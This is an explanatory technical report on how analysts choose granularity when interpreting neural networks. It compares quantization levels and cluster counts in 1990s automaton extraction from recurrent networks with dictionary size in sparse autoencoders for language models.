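# How finely to divide a network's activity: state partitions in 1990s automaton extraction and dictionary size in sparse autoencoders

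## What number does the analyst set, and what does it divide?

A neural network computes with lists of numbers called activations. Few of these numbers mean anything on their own, so to describe what a trained network does, researchers usually translate them into units that a person can name and count. In the 1990s, researchers did this by extracting finite automata, which are small machines with a fixed list of states, from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. More recently, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models. An SAE rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

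In automaton extraction, the analyst chooses how many intervals to divide each neuron's range into. With a sparse autoencoder, the analyst chooses how many entries the dictionary can hold. The trained network determines neither number, so an analyst who chose a different one might find different units.

### From hidden states to the states of an automaton

A recurrent network carries a list of activation values from one input symbol to the next. That list is its hidden state. In the networks that Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained, each of N hidden neurons has an output between 0 and 1, so the hidden state is a point in an N-dimensional cube. Each new symbol moves the point:

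$$S_i^{(t+1)} = g\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, S_j^{(t)} I_k^{(t)}\Big)$$

Here $S_j^{(t)}$ is the value of hidden neuron j at step t, $I_k^{(t)}$ is 1 if symbol k is the current input and 0 otherwise, the $W_{ijk}$ are the trained weights, and g is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron also serves as the output. If its value is above 0.5 when the string ends, the network accepts the string.

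A finite automaton does the same kind of job with much less machinery. It has an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a subset of accepting states, and a rule that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. It accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state. Omlin and Giles use the language of all strings of 0s and 1s without three consecutive 0s. The string 10010 belongs to it and 100010 does not. Four states are enough, since the machine only has to keep track of how many 0s have just gone by:

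| State | Situation | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | last symbol was not a 0 | B | A | yes |
| B | one 0 in a row | C | A | yes |
| C | two 0s in a row | D | A | yes |
| D | three 0s in a row have occurred | D | D | no |

The string 10010 takes the machine from A through A, B, C, A and B, and the machine accepts it. The string 100010 ends in D, so the machine rejects it. The machine needs at least four states because the strings 1, 10, 100 and 1000 must each lead to a different one. It already rejects 1000. One more 0 makes 100 unacceptable but not 10 or 1, and two more 0s make 10 unacceptable but not 1. Any other four-state machine for this language is the same machine with the states renamed, and computer scientists call this machine the minimal automaton.

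*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the most literal way to read an automaton off a recurrent network. Every hidden state that some string produces becomes a state of the automaton, and the automaton's transitions are the network's own transitions between hidden states. Two strings share a state if they leave the network at the same vector, because the network then responds identically to any further input. But two vectors of real numbers are often close without being equal, so the analyst has to decide how close they must be to count as one state.

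The analyst partitions the space of hidden states into non-overlapping regions, or cells, and treats all the hidden states in one cell as one state of the automaton. Omlin and Giles cut each neuron's output range into q equal intervals, where q is the quantization level. This makes $q^N$ cells for N neurons, so two neurons at q = 3 give nine cells. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) recounts that other researchers used clustering methods such as k-means. K-means assigns every point to the nearest of k centres, so the analyst sets the number of cells directly.

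The analyst has some reason to expect the cells to match real groups of hidden states. When Omlin and Giles trained a four-neuron network on the language of strings without three consecutive 0s and plotted its hidden states, the points formed clusters. They conjectured that collections of these clusters are the states of the automaton the network has learned. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls this the clustering hypothesis and states it more strongly: a network trained on such a language tends to group its hidden states into regions that match the minimal automaton. If the clusters are tight and far apart, many partitions will separate them equally well, so the analyst's number should hardly matter.

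*Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) describes what happens when a boundary between cells is badly placed. It calls the network's hidden states microstates and the cells macrostates. Suppose two microstates lie in the same cell, and the same symbol sends one to a second cell and the other to a third. The network is deterministic, but someone who sees only the cells sees the first cell lead sometimes to the second and sometimes to the third. A deterministic automaton allows only one of these moves. The partition has discarded the information needed to decide between them, and a different partition would have discarded different information.

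### From an activation vector to a sum of latents

A layer of a language model also has activations, which form a vector **x** of n numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A grid would divide this space into far too many cells to be useful. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons, where a single cut per neuron would already give $2^{512}$ cells, a number with 155 digits. They argue that such a space is only intelligible if it breaks down into components that we can understand separately.

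Their candidate components are directions. This assumes superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property such as "mentions a dog". Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. Since there are more directions than dimensions, some must overlap. An SAE is meant to recover the directions from the activation vectors alone.

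It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder. In simplified notation, the definition that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* is:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(E\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{a}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}$$

Here E and D are matrices of learned weights, and **a** and **b** are learned offsets. The encoder, on the left, turns the n activations into m numbers, usually with m much larger than n. The function σ sets many of them to exactly zero. In the simplest version, σ is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by a learned direction, then sums the results and a constant offset to produce **x̂**, an approximation of the original vector. Each learned unit, with its activation and direction, is called a latent.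 Much of the literature also calls it a feature, but this report uses "feature" for what the analyst hopes the latent represents.

Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity, with λ setting its weight. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use for S the sum of the latents' activations, each multiplied by the length of its direction. (Without that factor, training could lower the penalty for free by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.) The penalty does essential work. With m large enough, an SAE could reconstruct every vector exactly by keeping a great many latents on at once, and nobody would be any the wiser about the network.

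A trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a dictionary size m, which is the number of latents, and a sparsity L0, which is the average number of latents active on one input. The analyst fixes m before training. In a ReLU SAE, the analyst influences L0 only indirectly, through the sparsity coefficient λ. In a TopK SAE, the encoder keeps the k largest values and zeroes the rest, so the analyst sets L0 directly.

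Dictionary size (m) and the average number of latents active per token (L0) need not rise together. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, all with the same penalty. From the smallest dictionary (768 latents) to the largest (98,304), m grew 128-fold, while L0 rose from 35.2 to 43.9. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and in all three fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. A larger dictionary therefore mostly offers more alternatives for describing each input, and does not necessarily make the description longer.

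Sometimes m is an explicit guess at how many things there are to find. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a 2025 paper on reasoning in language models, uses TopK SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents because it treats m as the number of distinct reasoning mechanisms one expects and k as the number that a single sentence can involve.

### Cells exclude one another, latents fire together

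So q divides a space, while m divides up a vector. Each hidden state lies in exactly one cell, and the automaton keeps only the name of that cell. Eight cells therefore give eight possible descriptions, whereas eight latents with two active give 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs, each with two activation strengths. The number of combinations grows quickly. With 35 of 768 latents active, which is about what Leask and colleagues' smallest SAE has, there are more than $10^{60}$.

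Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) made this argument in general form in *Representation Learning*, before anyone applied SAEs to language models. A clustering method needs separate parameters for each region it distinguishes, so the number of regions grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. In a sparse code, each unit helps describe many inputs that are not near neighbours, and the number of distinguishable regions can grow exponentially with the number of active units.

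Leask and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent. The second SAE is sparser, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. But its nine latents are mutually exclusive and form a partition, and none of them represents the colour that blue squares and blue circles share.

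The distinction between the two kinds of unit is thus less sharp than it first appears, and *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) works out the geometry. An SAE also divides its input space into regions, one for each set of latents that can be active together, and within each region it acts as a fixed linear map plus a constant. A TopK SAE with m latents, k of them active at a time, has up to "m choose k" regions. Setting k = 1 leaves at most m regions, which form a weighted version of the nearest-centre partition that k-means produces. Even then, the SAE also gives the strength of its one active latent, whereas k-means gives only the nearest centre.

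Each cell in the 1990s grid is a combination of neuron ranges, so cutting the range of each of eight neurons once makes 256 cells. Two neighbouring cells differ in only one neuron, but the automaton labels them as separate states and does not record their similarity. The methods differ mainly in what the analyst counts and names, which is the regions themselves in automaton extraction and the parts that regions share in a sparse autoencoder.

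Changing q therefore has a different effect from changing m. Going from q = 2 to q = 4 divides every old cell into smaller ones, so the old partition can be recovered from the new one. Going from q = 2 to q = 3 moves the boundaries, so some new cells overlap more than one old cell. In both cases, the exact relation between the old and new partitions can be stated. Increasing m means training another SAE, usually from scratch, and nothing in the loss ties the new latents to the old ones, although several narrower latents often replace a broad one (feature splitting).

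An automaton also has a rule for what comes next, which an SAE lacks. An analyst can therefore run the automaton without the network and compare the two string by string. The SAE's loss treats every activation vector separately. Bricken and colleagues found latents that together behave somewhat like a finite automaton, but they had to look for this behaviour afterwards.

A few researchers have drawn on both traditions. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin (2023) retrained networks so that each hidden vector is a sum of a few discrete codes, each either present or absent. On data from a finite state machine with far more states than the network had neurons, the states got their own codes, and switching on a state's code made the network behave as if it were in that state. The research institute IAIFI describes MIPS, a method that uses an autoencoder with integer values to convert a recurrent network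 into a finite state machine.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) cites Omlin and Giles alongside the SAE literature and makes the most direct comparison, trying a partition and an SAE on the same activations. X trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, partitioned the activations into four cells with k-means, and counted the moves between cells. The score is the divergence between these counts and the true transition probabilities, with zero as a perfect match. When the visible symbols made the hidden state fairly easy to infer, the partition scored 0.114, and a version with an SAE of 128 latents, 16 of them active, scored 0.117. When the symbols were less revealing, the scores were 0.221 and 0.258. The SAE did not help, but k-means was given the correct number of states and only one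 SAE size was tested, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when either number changes.

### Canonical and analyst-independent units

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it leaves out no needed feature) and atomic (no member breaks down into smaller ones). They trace the conjecture that a large enough SAE might find such a set, the network's "true features", to Bricken and colleagues. But Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took their results to suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models.

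Automaton extraction has one advantage here, since every language that a finite automaton can recognise has exactly one minimal automaton. But this does not determine which language the analyst will get from a particular network at a particular q.

A weaker test is more useful for comparing the two methods. Under this test, units are analyst-independent if they come out the same under every reasonable choice of granularity, random seed and data. They need not be complete or atomic, so an SAE that always missed the same features and always returned the same divisible latents would pass. Passing also would not prove that the network had learned the units. In X's easiest setting, an untrained transformer scored 0.120, almost the same as the trained one, so a partition can find real states that training did not create.

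Under the definition's term "the same", two minimal automata either match after renaming the states or don't, whereas for latents sameness is a matter of degree. Leask and colleagues compare latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They count a latent as having a counterpart if the similarity is above 0.7 in their GPT-2 SAEs but above 0.4 in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, so the analyst sets a number for the comparison too.

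"Reasonable" is also easier to define for automata. A value of q is clearly too coarse if the resulting automaton misclassifies strings the network was trained on, and Omlin and Giles discarded such automata. SAE researchers have no equally clear criterion for rejecting a dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues write that they lack a gold standard for judging a dictionary, so they use the training loss as a proxy.

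## How did researchers in the 1990s choose the number of partitions?

Omlin and Giles extracted an automaton at quantization level q = 2, another at q = 3, and so on, and preferred the first one that classified every training string correctly. According to Jacobsson, the researchers who introduced the method had suggested the same procedure, although descriptions of the algorithm usually leave out the choice of q. Other researchers replaced the quantization grid with clustering, so they had to choose a number of clusters instead. Some of them advised starting with plenty of clusters and merging the surplus afterwards, which looks like the opposite of Omlin and Giles's approach.

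### From a grid to an automaton

For a given network and a given q, Omlin and Giles's extraction works like this:

1. Start from the network's initial hidden state. The cell that contains it becomes state 1 of the automaton.
2. From that hidden state, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet in turn and note which cell it lands in.
3. If the cell is new, add a state to the automaton and keep the hidden state that landed there as the cell's representative. If an earlier string has already reached the cell, record the transition and follow this path no further.
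4. Repeat from the representative of every new cell, taking shorter strings before longer ones (a breadth-first search), until every state has a transition for every symbol.
5. Mark a state as accepting if the output neuron is above 0.5 in its representative.
6. Minimise the automaton by merging states that no further input could tell apart.

Their worked example has two neurons and q = 3, so the hidden states lie in a square divided into nine cells. The language is again the strings without three consecutive 0s. The initial hidden state lies in cell 1, which is accepting. A 1 leaves the network in cell 1 and a 0 takes it to cell 2. (Omlin and Giles's text swaps these two symbols, but the automaton would then accept 000.) From cell 2, a 0 leads to cell 3 and a 1 to cell 4. The moves out of cells 3 and 4 add a fifth cell, and the moves out of that cell add a sixth. After that, every move leads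 to a cell already visited, so the search stops with three cells unvisited. Minimisation then reduces the six states to the four-state machine described earlier.

Because the search keeps one representative hidden state per cell and feeds symbols only from that state, it never runs into the conflict that a badly placed boundary causes, where one symbol leads from a single cell to two others. It therefore produces a deterministic automaton even from a bad partition, and the analyst discovers the problem only if the automaton misclassifies a string. The result can also depend on which hidden state the search reaches first in each cell, so trying the symbols in a different order might give a different automaton from the same grid. Omlin and Giles did not expect this to matter much, since minimisation removes many of the differences.

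### What happens when q goes up by one

Omlin and Giles used eight neurons in their main experiment, so q = 2 gives 256 cells, q = 3 gives 6,561 and q = 10 gives 100 million. The search visits only the cells that its paths reach, usually a small fraction. But Jacobsson points out that the worst case grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the search also slows as the alphabet grows. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) combined a method for learning automata exactly with an abstraction of the network's states, and this worked even with large state vectors.

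The step from q = 2 to q = 3 moves the boundaries instead of subdividing the old cells, and so does every later step, because consecutive values of q never have a cut in common. Of the 36 pairs of values from 2 to 10, only eight nest, meaning that the finer grid keeps all the cuts of the coarser one (3 and 6 are such a pair). So an analyst who tries q = 2, 3, 4 and so on is trying different partitions, not refining a single one.

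Whether q is odd or even also matters, because the network's threshold for accepting a string, 0.5, is a boundary between intervals only when q is even. When q is odd, 0.5 falls inside the middle interval. At q = 3 that interval runs from 0.33 to 0.67, so a third of all cells (2,187 of the 6,561) contain both accepting and rejecting hidden states. Jacobsson points out such a cell in an illustration with two neurons and q = 3. It could count as either accepting or rejecting, and the algorithm classifies it by the first hidden state that falls in it. At q = 9 the share of these cells is a ninth. If the output neuron stays close to 0 or 1, few hidden states will fall in them and the problem is minor. But there is no general reason to expect the automaton to improve steadily as q rises.

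### Taking the first consistent automaton

To find out which q gives the best automaton, Omlin and Giles needed a language whose correct automaton they knew. They generated a random minimal automaton with ten states and used it to label strings of 0s and 1s. Then they listed 1,000 strings, starting with the shortest and alternating between accepted and rejected ones, and made five training sets from the first 1,000, 700, 300, 100 and 50 of them. They trained 25 networks on each set, all with eight hidden neurons.

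Omlin and Giles extracted an automaton from every network at each q from 2 to 10. They discarded some of the automata from q = 2 or q = 3 because these misclassified training strings. The rest were consistent automata, which classified every training string correctly. A single network often produced several consistent automata that did not all accept the same language, so the training set alone could not show which was best.

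In all the experiments, the consistent automaton from the lowest q also had the fewest states. Omlin and Giles compared this smallest consistent automaton with the other consistent automata and with the networks themselves. These are the average error rates on 1,000 random strings, each 1,000 symbols long:

| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
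|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With 1,000 training strings, the smallest consistent automaton is almost perfect, while the others do about as badly as the network. The advantage shrinks as the training set does. At 50 strings, the other automata do slightly better, though the 90% confidence intervals overlap. On test strings of up to 15 symbols, the advantage is already negligible at 100 training strings (38.19% against 38.63%). Omlin and Giles conclude that the smallest consistent automaton always outperformed the others, which is a little too strong, because it did so only when the network had learned a fair amount of the grammar. With 50 training strings, the networks did worse than chance on the long strings. An earlier paper by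 Omlin, Giles and Miller, *Heuristics for the Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, reported a correlation between how well a network generalises and the rules extracted from it.

From these results, Omlin and Giles conjectured that the best model of the unknown grammar is the smallest consistent automaton, and that an analyst can find it by raising q from 2 and stopping at the first consistent automaton. They also supposed that a suitable q always exists, arguing that any set of whole numbers has a smallest member, so if some q gives a consistent automaton, there is a lowest one that does. That is true, but it doesn't show that at least one q gives a consistent automaton.

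Omlin and Giles suspected that a coarser grid does better because large automata overfit the training data. This can't be quite the usual kind of overfitting, because the extraction doesn't adjust the automaton to the training strings, which are used only afterwards to reject candidates.

One of their examples suggests another explanation. From a single network they obtained three different consistent automata, at q = 3, 6 and 8. The one from q = 3 was the automaton that had generated the training strings. The other two made errors, and the one from q = 6 made more than the one from q = 8. The grid for q = 6 includes every cut in the grid for q = 3, so its errors must have come from the distinctions added by the extra cuts.

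A low q probably works partly because it stops the search before strings get long enough for the network to start making mistakes. Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on strings of up to 10 to 20 symbols and found well-separated clusters of hidden states. When they fed in much longer strings, the clusters drifted into one another in 14 of 15 networks. In a coarse grid, the search soon returns to cells it has already visited, so it only uses hidden states that short strings produce. In a fine grid, it can keep finding new cells for longer, and some of those may exist only because the hidden state has drifted.

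### A model of the grammar or of the network?

The automaton with the near-perfect score in the first row of the table is a very good model of the grammar because it does not reproduce the network's errors. The network misclassified 4.59% of the long strings, while this automaton, the smallest consistent one, misclassified 0.02%. Each string has only two possible answers, so the automaton and the network disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. They must therefore have disagreed on between 4.57% and 4.61% of the strings.

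Jacobsson calls these two virtues accuracy and fidelity, terms taken from an earlier classification of rule-extraction methods. Accuracy is how well the extracted rules classify new examples, and fidelity is how well they mimic the network. Omlin and Giles's selection rule is designed for accuracy. They did not report how often each automaton agreed with its network, and for the larger automata this can't be worked out from the error rates alone. An automaton that is wrong on 4.41% of strings could disagree with the network on as few as 0.18% of them, if both make nearly the same mistakes, or on as many as 9%, if they make different ones.

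The automaton arguably describes what the network does before its hidden states drift. On strings of up to 15 symbols, the network's error rate was 0.84% and the automaton's was 0.01%, so the two disagreed on less than 1% of strings. Ignoring the drift helps a researcher who wants to recover the grammar. But the drift is part of how the network behaves, so the automaton would be less useful for predicting the network on long strings than its score suggests.

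The experiments in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* contain a much more extreme case, again with the language of strings without three consecutive 0s. The researchers trained networks for different numbers of passes through the data and extracted an automaton from each, using k-means clusters instead of a grid. They then tested both on strings of 200 symbols, nearly all of which contain 000 somewhere, so the right answer is nearly always to reject:

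| Passes through the data | Network, short strings | Network, 200 symbols | Extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99% correct | 0.44% correct | 0.24% correct |
| 40 | 100% correct | 0.97% correct | 100% correct |

(The paper labels these figures as errors, but its text treats 1.0 as perfect accuracy.)

After 40 passes, the network classified all the short test strings correctly but wrongly accepted almost every long one. The automaton extracted from it got every long string right, so it contradicted the network on about 99% of them. After 30 passes, the automaton and the network were both wrong on almost all the long strings, and they agreed on more than 99% of them. The researchers count the automaton from 40 passes as a successful extraction and the one from 30 passes as a failure. If the automata were judged by how well they describe what the network does with long strings, the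 ranking would be reversed.

The right q or number of clusters also depends on what the analyst wants to learn. A value that produces a correct automaton is good for recovering the grammar, but one that produces an incorrect automaton may be better for understanding the network.

### Choosing a number of clusters

Researchers clustered hidden states before anyone extracted complete automata from them. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a network with three hidden neurons to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. After 60,000 training strings, they tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical. The network accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected the rest.

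Cleeremans and colleagues then applied hierarchical clustering to the hidden states. This method builds a tree in which similar vectors sit on nearby branches. The analyst doesn't have to set the number of states in advance, but has to choose a height at which to cut the tree to get a list of them. They found that the large branches matched the nodes of the grammar, which determine what letters can come next. Within a branch, the hidden states were grouped further by the path that led to the node. At one node, for example, strings ending in VV, PS, XS and SXS each had their own group. A high cut therefore gives states that match the grammar's nodes, which a lower cut subdivides by some of their history.

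Cleeremans and colleagues could recognise the right height because they had written the grammar. Jacobsson makes the same point about the early studies in general, in which researchers labelled the clusters with the states of a machine they already knew. He suspects that training networks on such machines also encouraged later researchers to look for the same machines inside the networks.

The finer groups sometimes mattered to the task. In another experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues limited strings to eight letters, so the legal continuations depended on how long the string already was. A network with 15 hidden neurons learned to keep track of the length using small differences between hidden states. After TSSXXV it predicted two possible letters, and after TSSSXXV, which is one letter longer, it predicted only one. An analyst who merged these hidden states because they belonged to the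 same node would have lost a distinction that the network was using.

The match with the grammar also depended on the network's size. A network with more hidden neurons than the task required could still accept and reject the right strings, but its clusters no longer clearly matched the nodes. Cleeremans and colleagues concluded that hidden states correspond to the nodes only when the network's resources are severely constrained.

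In *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, Watrous and Kuhn chose the cuts from the recorded hidden states. They plotted the values that each neuron took and cut its range halfway between neighbouring peaks. Next, they ran strings through the network and looked for contradictions. If the same symbol led from one state to two different states, they moved or removed cuts to merge those two states. If a state was sometimes accepting and sometimes rejecting, they moved or added cuts to split it. Unlike Omlin and Giles's search, this procedure exposes the contradictions inside a cell, and Watrous and Kuhn adjusted the granularity until none were left.

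Watrous and Kuhn also used a simpler version with a single threshold, under which two hidden states count as the same if no neuron differs by more than that amount. Even among very small networks with similar tasks, the threshold that worked varied too much to provide a standard. For one network trained on strings consisting only of 1s, a threshold of 0.1 gave the minimal automaton. For a network trained on repetitions of 10, the threshold had to be 0.00001, 10,000 times finer, although both networks had three hidden neurons. For a second network trained on strings of 1s, they found a correct automaton at 0.06 but no partition that gave the minimal one.

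Zeng and colleagues used k-means. They took the centre of each cluster as its representative, set the network's hidden state to that centre, fed in a symbol, and recorded which centre was nearest to the result. Then they minimised the automaton. The languages they studied needed only two to seven states, but they found the results more reliable with a large k, such as 20. (They went on to design a network that rounds its hidden states during training, which removes the need to choose k.)

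This recommendation may be closer than it looks to Omlin and Giles's advice to keep q as low as possible. Zeng and colleagues' networks had four or five hidden neurons. For four neurons, the coarsest grid has 16 cells, and q = 3 gives 81. Twenty clusters is therefore large compared with the number of states in the automaton but small compared with the number of cells in most grids. Cluster and cell counts aren't strictly comparable, because every cluster contains recorded hidden states, whereas many grid cells are empty. Both recommendations also rely on minimisation to merge surplus states.

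The evidence about k is better than the evidence about most of these choices because *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* varied it systematically. The researchers used the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages of 0s and 1s that had become a standard test. For each language, they trained ten networks with different random initial hidden states and extracted an automaton from each at every k from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. When one symbol led from a cluster to several others, they kept the most frequent transition. They counted an extraction as successful if the automaton classified every test string correctly.

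On average, 75% of extractions succeeded. The rate was 100% for the easiest language, strings of only 1s, and 50% for the hardest. For five of the seven languages, when k was below 8, the results were poor and varied a lot between extractions. At higher values of k, accuracy rose and most of the variation disappeared, including the variation between networks.

Some of the failures come from the range of k, since three clusters can never produce an automaton with five states. The networks also needed more states than the minimal automata have. The researchers had trained them only on strings of at least three symbols, and some extracted automata used extra states to track this minimum length. For three of the languages, the minimal automata have 5, 4 and 5 states, while the extracted ones had 6, 5 and 7. An analyst who set k to the exact number of states in the minimal automaton would therefore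 have set it too low. The 75% is best read as an average over reasonable and unreasonable settings, and the experiment supports choosing k well above the expected number of states.

According to the paper, extra clusters do little harm because k-means first finds the large groups of hidden states. Any further clusters mostly pick up outliers, which minimisation then merges into other states. Consistent with this, a measure of how well the clusters were separated was poor and erratic when k was below 6 and changed little at higher values.

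Larger networks also made k easier to choose. On the hardest language, networks with more than 20 hidden neurons gave the correct automaton at most values of k, while smaller networks did so over a narrower range. This appears to conflict with Cleeremans and colleagues, who found that extra hidden neurons blurred the match between clusters and grammar. The networks and tasks differed, but minimisation probably explains much of the discrepancy. Cleeremans and colleagues compared the clusters with the grammar directly, so a grammar node split into several clusters counted as a mismatch. Minimisation would merge those clusters if they responded in the same way to all further input.

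By 2006, Jacobsson had listed eight ways to divide up the hidden states, including grids, k-means and hierarchical clustering. He found no consensus about which to use and no study that compared them for extracting automata. So the preferences for a low q and for a high k each rest on experiments with one method.

All the recommendations so far also come from languages with a known automaton. Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues, in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked without one. They took 106 sentences from a primary school reader, replaced each word with its category (noun, verb, article and so on), and trained a network with nine hidden neurons to predict the next category. It was right 69% of the time. They then clustered its hidden states with k-means and built ten automata, with k ranging from 6 to 22. Here is how often some of them predicted the next category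 correctly:

| Number of states (k) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 6 | 43% |
| 8 | 54% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 12 | 57% |
| 16 | 59% |
| 18 | 60% |
| 20 | 60% |
| 22 | 59% |

No automaton in this range classified everything correctly, so Schellhammer and colleagues would never have stopped under a rule like Omlin and Giles's. The score levels off at around k = 16 to 18, still nine points below the network's. The plateau is a reason not to go much higher, but it doesn't show that the network has 18 states. They treated k as a trade-off, because automata with fewer states are easier to understand but predict less well. The automaton they drew as a diagram has eight states, and they left out its rarest transitions to keep the diagram readable.

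## Do different partitions lead to the same automaton?

Different partitions lead to the same minimal automaton whenever the automata extracted from them accept the same language. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever continuation is added to both (including none), the results are either both in the language or both outside it. By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when all possible strings fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the minimal automaton then has one state per class.

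For the language of strings without three consecutive 0s, all strings that contain 000 form one class, because no continuation can make them acceptable. The class of any other string depends only on how many 0s it ends with, because a continuation can complete a 000 only by adding to those 0s or by containing 000 itself. That number can be zero, one or two, so there are at most four classes. There are exactly four, because the strings 1, 10, 100 and 1000 are all in different classes, as shown above. These classes are states A to D of the four-state machine.

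This derivation doesn't involve a network or a grid. If one analyst extracts an automaton with six states at q = 3 and another extracts one with 40 states at q = 7, minimisation turns both into the same machine as long as they accept the same language. Omlin and Giles note that the minimised automata may be identical over ranges of q. Automata that accept different languages remain different after minimisation, so whether different partitions of one network lead to the same minimised automaton depends on whether they give the same language.

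### States that belong to the network

The Myhill–Nerode definition also works for hidden states. Kolen's *Fool's Gold*, a critique of automaton extraction, starts from the principle that two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. This principle groups a network's hidden states without any choice of q, although the groups depend on what counts as an output.

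Tiňo, Horne and colleagues (1995), in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that when a network reproduces a finite-state machine without error on strings of every length, its hidden states can be grouped by the outputs they lead to. The groups that the network can reach match the states of the minimal machine one to one, with the same transitions. In one experiment, they trained a network with two state neurons on a three-state machine. They covered the space of hidden states with a fine lattice of points, ran the same test strings from each point, and grouped the points that gave the same outputs. This produced three connected regions, one for each state of the machine. Any partition will recover such a machine if no cell contains reachable hidden states from more than one region.

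There may be no q fine enough to guarantee this. For any single test string, a small enough change to the hidden state leaves the output unchanged. But membership of a group depends on infinitely many strings, and as they get longer, the largest change that leaves the output unchanged may shrink towards zero. Tiňo and colleagues point out that a hidden state can then have neighbours arbitrarily close to it that belong to a different group.

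Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by requiring the network to work despite noise. His theorem is that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton. It rests on these assumptions:

- The network recognises a regular language, meaning one that some finite automaton can recognise, and does so for strings of every length.
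- At each step, noise can move the hidden state by any distance up to some fixed ε greater than zero.
- The accepting and rejecting hidden states form two closed regions (regions that include their own boundaries), and every noisy run ends in the correct one. The network never makes a mistake, however unlucky the noise.

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of an online text on recurrent networks, states the conclusion more exactly. The state space must contain separate closed sets, one for each state of the automaton, each with a nonempty interior. This means each set has some volume, so a fine enough grid can't miss it.

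A short argument shows why noise helps. Suppose a string takes the noiseless network to the hidden state h. With noise, the same string could have ended anywhere within ε of h, so every point in that ball must give the right verdict on every continuation. Now take two hidden states that correspond to different states of the minimal automaton. Their balls can't overlap, because some continuation would require a shared point to both accept and reject. The two hidden states must therefore be more than 2ε apart. In a grid with N neurons, two points in the same cell are at most $\sqrt{N}/q$ apart, so no cell can mix two states of the automaton once

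$$q \geq \frac{\sqrt{N}}{2\varepsilon}$$

Every q at or above this threshold gives the same minimised automaton. With eight neurons and ε = 0.05, the guarantee starts at q = 29. Coarser grids may also work, but without this guarantee.

This seems to contradict Omlin and Giles's advice to keep q low, but their networks didn't meet Casey's conditions. Even the best-trained ones misclassified 4.59% of the long strings. A finer grid can pick up more of a network's mistakes, so their automata wouldn't necessarily improve as q rose.

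Casey also concluded that a network that works reliably under noise can recognise only regular languages. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen found an error in his proof. He had assumed that a closed, bounded region can contain only finitely many separate sets with an interior. But the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on all fit between 0 and 1. Maass and Orponen gave a valid proof, and Casey (1998) published his own in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*. The conclusion also follows from the balls of radius ε. They are all the same size, so only finitely many fit into the state space without overlapping, and the language can have only finitely many classes.

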